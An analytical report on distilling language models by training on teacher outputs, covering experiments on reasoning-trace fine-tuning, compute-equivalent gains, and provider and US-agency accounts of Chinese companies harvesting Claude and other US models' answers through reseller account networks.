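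A student model can also match its teacher on one test and be less capable elsewhere. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, criticises researchers for assuming that a student with the same main score as its teacher has kept the ability behind it. The explanations used to train Orca could teach it a method of reasoning, but with 13 billion parameters it would still lack many of the facts that a larger model had learned.

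### How people read the results

Some accounts of the Berkeley paper soon claimed more than its experiments could support. Analytics India Magazine wrote that imitation "fails big time". DAIR.AI's course page *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* wrongly names GPT-4 as the teacher instead of ChatGPT, and describes the base model's abilities as a limit that imitation cannot raise. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a policy paper, cites the Berkeley work but makes the opposite claim, that research has shown "equally powerful imitation models" to be possible.

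Gudibande and colleagues were more careful, writing that imitation was useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic replies, but that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied set of examples. They noted that they had used only simple methods to collect data and had not used ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning. They also warned that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make its lead look bigger than it was.

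Teacher models have also improved since then, and datasets have grown. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training methods, Lambert says that GPT-3.5-turbo was not reliable enough to write training data, and that the approach began to work only with models of GPT-4's class. He puts Alpaca's dataset at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, at about 10 billion. That is 67 times the largest amount the Berkeley team tried.

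More data matters because models learn style faster than reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that models learned the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. Experiments that use few examples will therefore tend to produce models that imitate the teacher's style well but gain little else.

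The importance of the base model is the finding that has held up best, but it is less reassuring than it first seemed. In 2023, LLaMA held imitators back. But Gudibande and colleagues also concluded that a group whose base model is as good as its rival's can easily copy the rival's behaviour without paying for expensive fine-tuning data. Published base models soon improved. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA with its successor, LLaMA-2, and kept the same fine-tuning examples, the student's GSM8K score rose from 40.5 to 53.0 per cent.

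## What experiments since 2025 found about copying reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with six smaller models fine-tuned on its answers. The ChatGPT copies of 2023 had often gained little on tests of school mathematics, but the six smaller models gained tens of points on much harder problems. The main difference was that their training data included R1's reasoning traces.

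### Why traces changed the result

If the answer to a competition problem is 204, a student model trained on the bare answer gets one or two tokens to learn from, and they contain nothing about how to reach it. A reasoning trace for the same problem runs to thousands of tokens, and training adjusts the student's probabilities at every one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, and over 18,000 on the hardest.

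Traces also include the checking and false starts that people often leave out of written solutions. A model trained on human solutions therefore seldom learns to catch its own errors. DeepSeek obtained better examples by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, with no example traces, and rewarding correct final answers and a fixed output format. Over about 5.3 million attempts, the resulting model, R1-Zero, began to check its steps and try alternative approaches. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

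GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning trace, scored 9.3 per cent on the same test. Taking its most common answer out of 64 attempts raised the score only to 13.4 per cent, because each attempt started afresh and could not correct an earlier one. A student model trained on traces can learn to correct itself without repeating the millions of attempts its teacher needed to learn this.

### The R1 students

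DeepSeek fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without using reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt. MATH contains competition problems of mixed difficulty, GPQA Diamond contains 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

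| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
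| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the largest student is much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the ordinary chat version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.7 on AIME and 49.0 on GPQA. Measured from those scores, the R1 student closed about 86 per cent of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58 per cent on GPQA, probably because AIME needs a good method and school mathematics, while GPQA also needs specialist facts.

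The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the same pattern more sharply. DeepSeek presents it as remarkable that a model this small beats leading closed models, and it did beat GPT-4o on the two mathematics tests. But on GPQA, where random guessing gives 25 per cent, it scored 33.8 per cent against GPT-4o's 49.9.

### How few examples are enough

Within weeks, two teams claimed that a student model needs far fewer than 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, whose traces customers could see at the time, write a solution to each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which costs about $27 at current rental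 prices.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 problems. They chose these from a pool of tens of millions by removing the problems that strong models solved reliably. The solutions came from people and from several models, including R1, and the team kept those with clear steps and frequent checks.

All the students in the next table started from a version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

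| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 817 (LIMO) | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 (s1) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 59,000 (full s1 pool) | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| 800,000 (R1 student) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Small differences in these scores mean little. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Ye and colleagues scored the untrained model at 16.5, while Muennighoff and colleagues scored it at 26.7. But the gain from training on about a thousand examples is far too big to be noise, and so is the further gain on AIME from training on 800,000.

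The $27 covers only the final training run. Muennighoff and colleagues paid for 59,000 traces and selected 1,000 of them. The selection mattered, because a model trained on 1,000 random examples from the pool scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on the whole pool took 394 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,500.

They also raised s1's score on AIME to 56.7 by suppressing the stop signal whenever the model was about to stop reasoning and adding the word "Wait", which often made it recheck its work. They presented this as reproducing how OpenAI's o1 improves with longer reasoning. Wu (2025) disputes this in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*. He finds that scores rise with reasoning length largely because the model's reasoning was cut short in the low-length runs. Models trained by reinforcement learning can exceed their earlier best when they reason for longer,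 whereas adding "Wait" improves scores little.

### Teaching a skill or drawing one out

Both teams believe that their examples taught the model almost nothing new. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason in pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. Ye and colleagues hypothesize more generally that if a base model has the relevant knowledge, a few good demonstrations will bring out complex reasoning, however hard the task.

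Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning an older base model, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and design as the newer model but was pre-trained on less and poorer mathematical text. It scored 10.0 on AIME and 60.4 on MATH, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer model. The s1 traces support the same conclusion, since training on them worked even though only 54 per cent reached the right answer. A student model could hardly have learned correct mathematics from the other 46 per cent, but it could have learned to work at length and check itself.

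The results from larger datasets are hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning only activates abilities the base model already has. If 1,000 examples were enough to activate all of those abilities, 800,000 should not have added 15 points or more on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether 1,000 examples can match the result from 800,000.

A skill that is "already present" in a model did not necessarily come from ordinary text. Ettinger and colleagues put reasoning traces into the later phases of Olmo 3's pre-training to prepare the model for fine-tuning. Other developers may do the same without publishing it. DeepSeek says that its base model was trained on many web pages containing answers from OpenAI models, although the company did not seek them out. The ability that a thousand examples activate may therefore come partly from earlier distillation.

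DeepSeek tried to rule this out with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 22.3 on AIME, compared with 7.9 for the standard chat version. The model evidently had some capacity for reasoning without any traces to copy, but its score was well below the 55.5 that the 7-billion-parameter R1 student reached from a newer base.

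The most plausible reading is that a small set of exchanges makes an existing ability usable, and a large set also improves it. A thousand exchanges are easy to hide from a provider among ordinary use, while hundreds of thousands leave a record. But the small set is useful only to a developer whose base model is already good at the subject.

### Open recipes and the choice of teacher

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments to learn what makes a good set of reasoning traces. They changed one step of data generation at a time, and in each experiment generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

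Some common practices did not help. Discarding doubtful answers did not significantly improve the student model compared with keeping everything, and drawing programming questions from 16 sources produced a worse student than using the best two. Asking the teacher model for 16 different solutions to each question worked about as well as finding new questions, so an imitator can build a large dataset from a short list of problems.

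The most surprising result was that a model with lower test scores made a better teacher. R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller Qwen model, by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems. But when trained on mathematics questions, students of QwQ-32B averaged 44.2 across all tests and students of R1 averaged 41.6. When trained on programming questions, they averaged 44.2 and 42.3 respectively. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30.

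One possible explanation is the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured, since a student may be unable to imitate a teacher that is too far ahead. Another is that QwQ-32B and the student are both Qwen models, so QwQ's text may already be closer to what the student would write. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that teachers with the same origin as the student were critical for stable training. The OpenThoughts experiments do not separate these explanations. In either case, blocking access to the best model may do less to stop imitators than its rank suggests.

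The final OpenThoughts dataset has 1.2 million examples, all with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on it, scored 53.3 on the 2025 AIME, where Guha and colleagues measured R1's 7-billion-parameter student at 38.0. They also report a 20-point lead on GPQA, but other measurements of the R1 student cast doubt on it. They measured that student at 33.2, while DeepSeek had measured it at 49.1, and Ettinger and colleagues later measured it at 54.4, ahead of OpenThinker3's 47.6. OpenThinker3 kept its lead in mathematics in the later test, 57.2 to 40.2.

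Olmo 3 shows what imitation contributes to a complete training recipe. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces alone brought the 32-billion-parameter model to 66.2 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 56.3 for R1's own student of the same size. But when Ettinger and colleagues continued fine-tuning on traces from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, scores fell. They took this as a sign that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation.

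They also paired each of those traces with an answer to the same prompt from a tiny Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the Qwen3-32B answer. This raised its AIME score to 70.7. Olmo 3 no longer improved by copying the Qwen3-32B answers, but it could still learn from the contrast between good and bad reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the score further, to 78.1.

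### How much compute copying saves

To compare such results with chip limits and compute thresholds, they have to be expressed in computing power. The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain. For a given test score s,

G(s) = C₀(s) ÷ C₁(s)

where C₀(s) is the training compute needed to reach s without a technique and C₁(s) is the compute needed with it. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and copied traces matches one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no traces, the gain is 5. It has no single value, because the same pair of models may be level on one test and far apart on another.

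Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that copying saves several times the compute, but probably not ten times. The estimate combines three pieces of evidence, the first of which is the R1 students. Distillation into the Qwen models replaced multiple orders of magnitude of pre-training compute as measured by MATH, but only a severalfold amount as measured by GPQA. Epoch AI regards a gap that wide as a reason to distrust any single test.

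Olmo 3, the second case, competes with the best open-weight models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the gain from distillation, because the team improved much else too. The comparison is also weaker because Olmo 3 and Qwen3-32B are not equally able on every task. Olmo 3 beats Qwen3-32B by 78.1 to 70.9 on the 2025 AIME but trails it by about ten points on GPQA.

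OpenAI's "mini" models are a third piece of evidence. Epoch AI thinks it plausible, judging by their speed, that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 per cent of the time. But OpenAI can use all of GPT-5's output probabilities, which an outside imitator cannot. Human preference is also a lenient test, as the Vicuna episode showed.

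These comparisons measure savings in different things: pre-training compute in one case, data in another and parameters in the third. Epoch AI says that it is unclear how the last two translate into compute, and it calls its conclusion a weak guess. It adds several reasons why the saving may be smaller in practice:

- Students get worse as they shrink. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities.
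- A developer can tune a student to well-known tests, which makes it look better than it is.
- Leading companies can keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.
- A student still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many settings.

A several-fold saving matters a good deal for a rule based on a fixed amount of compute. It would only partly offset the disadvantage of a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power.

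### What the students lack

The savings are largest on narrow tests because the student models' abilities are narrow. Ettinger and colleagues ran several small models through the same set of tests, which makes the losses easy to see. In the table, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit, and PopQA tests knowledge of people and things, many of them obscure.

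| Model | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | IFEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 40.2 | 26.1 | 59.6 | 12.8 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 57.2 | 34.9 | 51.7 | 18.0 |
| Nvidia OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B | 73.1 | 22.4 | 42.5 | 14.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuning only | 57.6 | 57.9 | 77.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.8 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 24.3 |

Judged on competition mathematics alone, Nvidia's model would look like the strongest in the table. It beats Qwen3 8B on that test, but it solves about a quarter as many logic puzzles and fails to follow more than half of its instructions.

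Copying does not directly cause every loss, since the Olmo 3 model in the fourth row had also learned from traces. Its training set included chat, safety and instruction-following examples alongside mathematics and code. In a smaller experiment, adding up to 100,000 instruction-following examples to a base mix of reasoning traces raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4. An imitator can therefore copy a broader range of abilities, but has to request examples of each kind separately.

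Knowledge is harder to copy. On PopQA, the Olmo 3 model did better than the narrower student models but answered only about one question in five correctly, and a related 32-billion-parameter model answered about one in three. Ettinger and colleagues think Qwen3's small models are strong on knowledge because Alibaba distilled them from its largest model. If they are right, fine-tuning on a million or so purchased answers limits a student's knowledge more than distillation by the teacher's owner does.

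The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. Guha and colleagues set some tests aside until they had finished designing their dataset. On problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, their model OpenThinker3 scored 42.7, up from 2.0 for the model it started from. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, it scored 10.2, below the starting model's 12.7. The training carried over to new problems of a familiar kind but not to this much broader exam. Ye and colleagues are more optimistic. Their student model improved on Chinese-language exams although its training set contained no Chinese problems, and its GPQA score rose by almost 19 points. But these gains are still on exam questions with short answers that a program or a grader can check.

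Agents are harder to copy because each step they take, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, affects what they see next. A teacher's record of a finished task fits the student's situation only while the student takes the same steps, so errors should compound more than they do in copied text. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for good training data to agentic models. R1 was a weak teacher for this kind of work. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to check, and R1 scored 49.2 on a test of real programming tasks, against 42.0 for DeepSeek-V3.

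### Whether reinforcement learning makes copying matter less

Lambert argued in 2026 that distillation is losing importance. In his account, developers use it mainly to seed reasoning behaviour, with about a million prompts, before a long process of generating and filtering more data and then running extensive reinforcement learning. As they expand the reinforcement learning, copied examples contribute a smaller share of the final performance. He also notes that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have both struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. He thinks copying still helps when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics problems, on which US models are far ahead.

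Beren, a blogger at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argued in June 2026 that copied traces are a convenient start, but that the large gains come from a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. In Beren's view, the hard part is building varied tasks and reliable checks, which a teacher model's answers don't supply. Beren added that if Chinese developers lost access to US models, they could pay experts at home to write solutions, as US companies already do. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs because this is much cheaper than hiring people, so Beren has both an interest in the practice and first-hand knowledge of it.

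Their strongest example is R1-Zero, which reached 77.9 on AIME without copied traces. The finished R1 scored only 1.9 points more. The larger companies have since moved further in this direction. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into one student of 250 billion parameters, using a version of the method that DeepSeek used for V4. In *MOPD*, the same general method closed 91 to 95 per cent of the gap between student and teachers in every field. This method is also a form of distillation, but API customers cannot use it.

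The best evidence against Lambert comes from the same DeepSeek paper. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared it with the R1 student of the same size, which had learned only by copying R1.

| Qwen 32B trained by | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
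| copying R1 alone | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that training a smaller model with large-scale reinforcement learning takes enormous computing power, and that the result may still not match a distilled model. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores.

Training a model on copied reasoning traces before reinforcement learning may help so much because the model can then learn from more questions. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts each question 16 times, and each score is compared with the group's average. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. When each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 1.6 per cent for p = 0.001 and 81 per cent for p = 0.1. Copied traces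 that raised p from 0.001 to 0.1 would therefore make about 50 times as many questions useful.

Beren replies that this first step is seldom the main obstacle, since a developer can sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train on those. That is probably true for a company with a large model and plenty of chips, but less true for developers short of both, who are the most likely to imitate.

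DeepSeek's comparison dates from early 2025, and reinforcement learning has improved since. But Lambert's claim is about copying's share of a finished model's performance, and even a small share can matter a lot if it makes the rest affordable. That share also varies by skill. Olmo 3 reached most of its final mathematics score after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, but its score on a demanding test of following exact instructions rose from 37.0 to 68.1 in later training stages, with nearly all of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

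### How this fits with the results of 2023

The amount of imitation data does not explain why copying ChatGPT disappointed and copying R1 worked. At 5,000 tokens per trace, the s1 dataset comes to about 5 million tokens, a thirtieth of what Gudibande and colleagues used without improving their student models' test scores.

Both the training data and the base models had changed since 2023. ChatGPT's answers mostly gave conclusions, whereas reasoning traces include the steps that lead to them. Base models had also seen far more mathematics by 2025. Ye and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in all, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone. When they trained an older Qwen model on their examples, it failed much as the imitation models of 2023 had.

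Two of the earlier findings still hold. Gudibande and colleagues had more success copying a single task than copying ChatGPT as a whole, and the R1 students are also specialists, though at far harder tasks. Fine-tuning also still adds few facts. A developer who wants a model that is strong in one field with checkable answers can now get most of that strength by copying, if someone has published a good enough base model. Matching a frontier model in every field still takes a large base model and reinforcement learning, both of which need chips.

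## What the records of real extraction campaigns show

Controlled experiments show only what copying can achieve. The main evidence of how much copying companies do comes from US AI providers, which log the requests they receive and began publishing findings from those logs in February 2026. A provider can see an imitator's requests, but not the model it then trained.

### What the providers reported

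Anthropic gave the most detailed account, on 23 February. It accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers on very different scales.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about four-fifths | coding and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
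| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1 per cent | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but sent the fewest requests. In some, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which could supply the scores for reinforcement learning. In others, it asked for written-out reasoning or for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the inoffensive versions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

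MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that run large numbers of fake accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies "with high confidence" from IP addresses, the data attached to each request and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's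 published product plans.

This is good evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's published conclusions because it did not release the logs. The company also has reasons to stress the threat. It competes with the firms it accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which it argued for again in the announcement.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February, in a letter to the US House of Representatives committee on competition with China. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US companies' work and said it had detected new ways of disguising the requests. The letter was also an attempt to influence policy. Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the same committee gives the letter's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

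Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies "globally" and named none. Mahmood and Toner both told Congress that the attacks Google had detected came from Chinese companies. They may be right, but Google's report does not establish it.

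The Next Web reports that Anthropic also accused Alibaba, around April, of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude, but it gives no figures. If the description is accurate, Alibaba's campaign was bigger than MiniMax's, and the February total of 16 million exchanges leaves out the largest campaign.

### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be a one-line reply or a long piece of working, so the number of exchanges says little about the amount of training data. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumed that each exchange with Moonshot and MiniMax produced between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. He left out DeepSeek because its share was so small. The two companies' exchanges add up to 16.4 million, which gives

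16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounded this to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The assumed length is the weak point, since Anthropic did not publish the actual average. The range is plausible for long reasoning, but an agent working on a program also writes many short replies, such as a command to open a file. If the average were 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion.

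The next table applies Lambert's assumption to each company and compares the results with known fine-tuning sets.

| Data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| s1 (1,000 reasoning traces) | about 5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | 6.4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 | about 10 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 34 to 85 billion |
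| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 130 to 325 billion |

The figure for R1 is an Epoch AI estimate cited by CNAS, and it is somewhat higher than the 4 billion implied by Epoch AI's essay on copying. CNAS overstates the gap when it argues that the copied tokens, even if divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal third of Lambert's range would be 8 to 21 times R1's set, and the actual shares were far from equal. DeepSeek's share would be smaller than the set it had used for R1.

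Lambert draws the same distinction between the companies. He thinks 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and probably came from a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. He thinks the other two companies' volume could meaningfully improve a model. He considers it very reasonable to expand a dataset like Olmo 3's tenfold, to 200 billion tokens, which is within his estimated range for the two companies combined.

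But a company does not train on every token it collects. Lambert notes that developers often use a strong model to process and refine existing data, which can use many tokens and produce only a few good ones for training. The resellers also mix customers' requests together, so the count could be too high if Anthropic failed to separate the imitators' requests from the rest.

Other gaps in the logs make the count too low. Customers can reach the same models through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or replies with the model's developer. CNAS points out that a campaign spread over several such services leaves each company with only a fragment of the evidence. It believes the true volume is far larger than the published figures.

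Even an exact count would be a poor guide to how much a student model improved. The s1 experiment produced a large gain in mathematics from about 5 million tokens, while training on some much larger datasets has made student models worse.

### The advisory on six companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of systematic extraction. Their advisory gives more detail than earlier government statements about which models each company used. The table combines details from The Next Web, from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and from CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

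| Company | Period | US models | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | from late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | reasoning, agents' tasks, legal and other specialist writing |
| Moonshot AI | from mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | software engineering, mathematics, agents' reasoning, images |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | customer service, agents' tasks |
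| MiniMax | – | Claude, Gemini | reasoning, data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 | reasoning, coding, agents' tasks |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning |

The agencies are much vaguer about volume. They report billions of tokens across millions of exchanges for all six companies, while Lambert estimates hundreds of billions for two. "Billions" could include hundreds of billions, but if the agencies meant less than that, Lambert assumed too many tokens per exchange.

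Several of the listed teachers were released too late to have been used to train the original R1, and the same is true for V3. The agencies also say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last few weeks of K3's development, which is enough time for fine-tuning but not for pre-training a large model.

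The advisory is also not fully independent of what the companies had already published. It repeats the account of MiniMax switching its traffic within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures about networks of false accounts. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but a reader cannot tell which findings rest on it.

The agencies are cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government directed or coordinated the campaigns. The advisory is part of a wider policy effort that includes a White House memorandum from April, so the agencies were supporting a position their government had already taken.

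### What Chinese documents show

Chinese organisations have publicly described some of their own distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation had moved beyond academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare training material for smaller Chinese models.

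The examples that come with figures are small. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. MiniMax's exchanges with Claude outnumber those 5,000 answers by 2,600 to one. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

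Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In *DistilQwen2.5*, Wang, Yan and colleagues describe a similar practice at Alibaba Cloud, where closed models select, rewrite and refine training examples. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

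A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that extraction appeals to Chinese teams because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, keep it if it is useful, and train a local system on it.

These documents show that distillation is routine, but they do not establish the agencies' charge of industrial-scale extraction from US models. A factory can distil a large Chinese model into a small one without involving an American company. The Chinese government encourages distillation in its January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing, but Reuters found no government document directing companies to distil US models. Toner notes that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, and that most people accept this as long as the result does not compete with the original.

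AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on military uses. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) separately reviews dozens of papers. In one, a Chinese military unit trained small models on GPT-3.5's output to summarise computer code. The unit found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between a small model's summaries and GPT-3.5's. This fits the early experiments on ChatGPT, in which student models copied a single task far better than they copied everything ChatGPT could do. It also means that a military user can benefit from a student model that is far from the frontier.

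Cheung's review, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in its summary but calls its role "not decisive" in its conclusion. The papers it reviews are unlikely to settle the question, because Chinese journals take one to two years to publish and most of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung thinks the papers show the minimum that Chinese developers can now do.

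In one of the papers, a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested finished Chinese models for signs of training on foreign models' output, using prompts designed to make them misstate their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max said it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest that text from those US models reached the training data, but it may have come from ordinary web pages, which is how DeepSeek explains the OpenAI answers in its data. The test also does not measure how much the text improved either model.

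### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

A provider can learn from its logs how many requests a company sent, which abilities it was after and sometimes who was behind the accounts, but not whether the company trained on the replies, how much it discarded, or how good its model would have been without them. Anthropic followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the launch of the model but published no estimate of what the model gained. Anthropic also says Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement.

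The US agencies go further and describe distillation as "the core" of the companies' development strategy. A US official familiar with July talks between the two governments told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Evidence of large and persistent campaigns supports the agencies' statement much better than the official's, because a company can build its plans around distillation and still owe most of its progress to other things.

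Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation and that it clearly helped. But she considered it unlikely to be the main factor, and said that public information did not show how large its role was. She thought several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists. She heads a university research centre, so she has less at stake than the companies, although she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

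Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations similarly told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. People close to these companies have an obvious interest in crediting the engineers, but Toner, who does not share that interest, agrees with them on this point.

Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial to what Chinese companies achieve after pre-training. In early 2026, he thought Claude's skill as an agent was a good target for copying, but he expected other models to catch up within months, so imitators would have many models to copy. Lambert has an interest here too, because stricter rules on distillation could affect work like that of the Olmo 3 team, which used millions of chip-hours to generate training data with other models.

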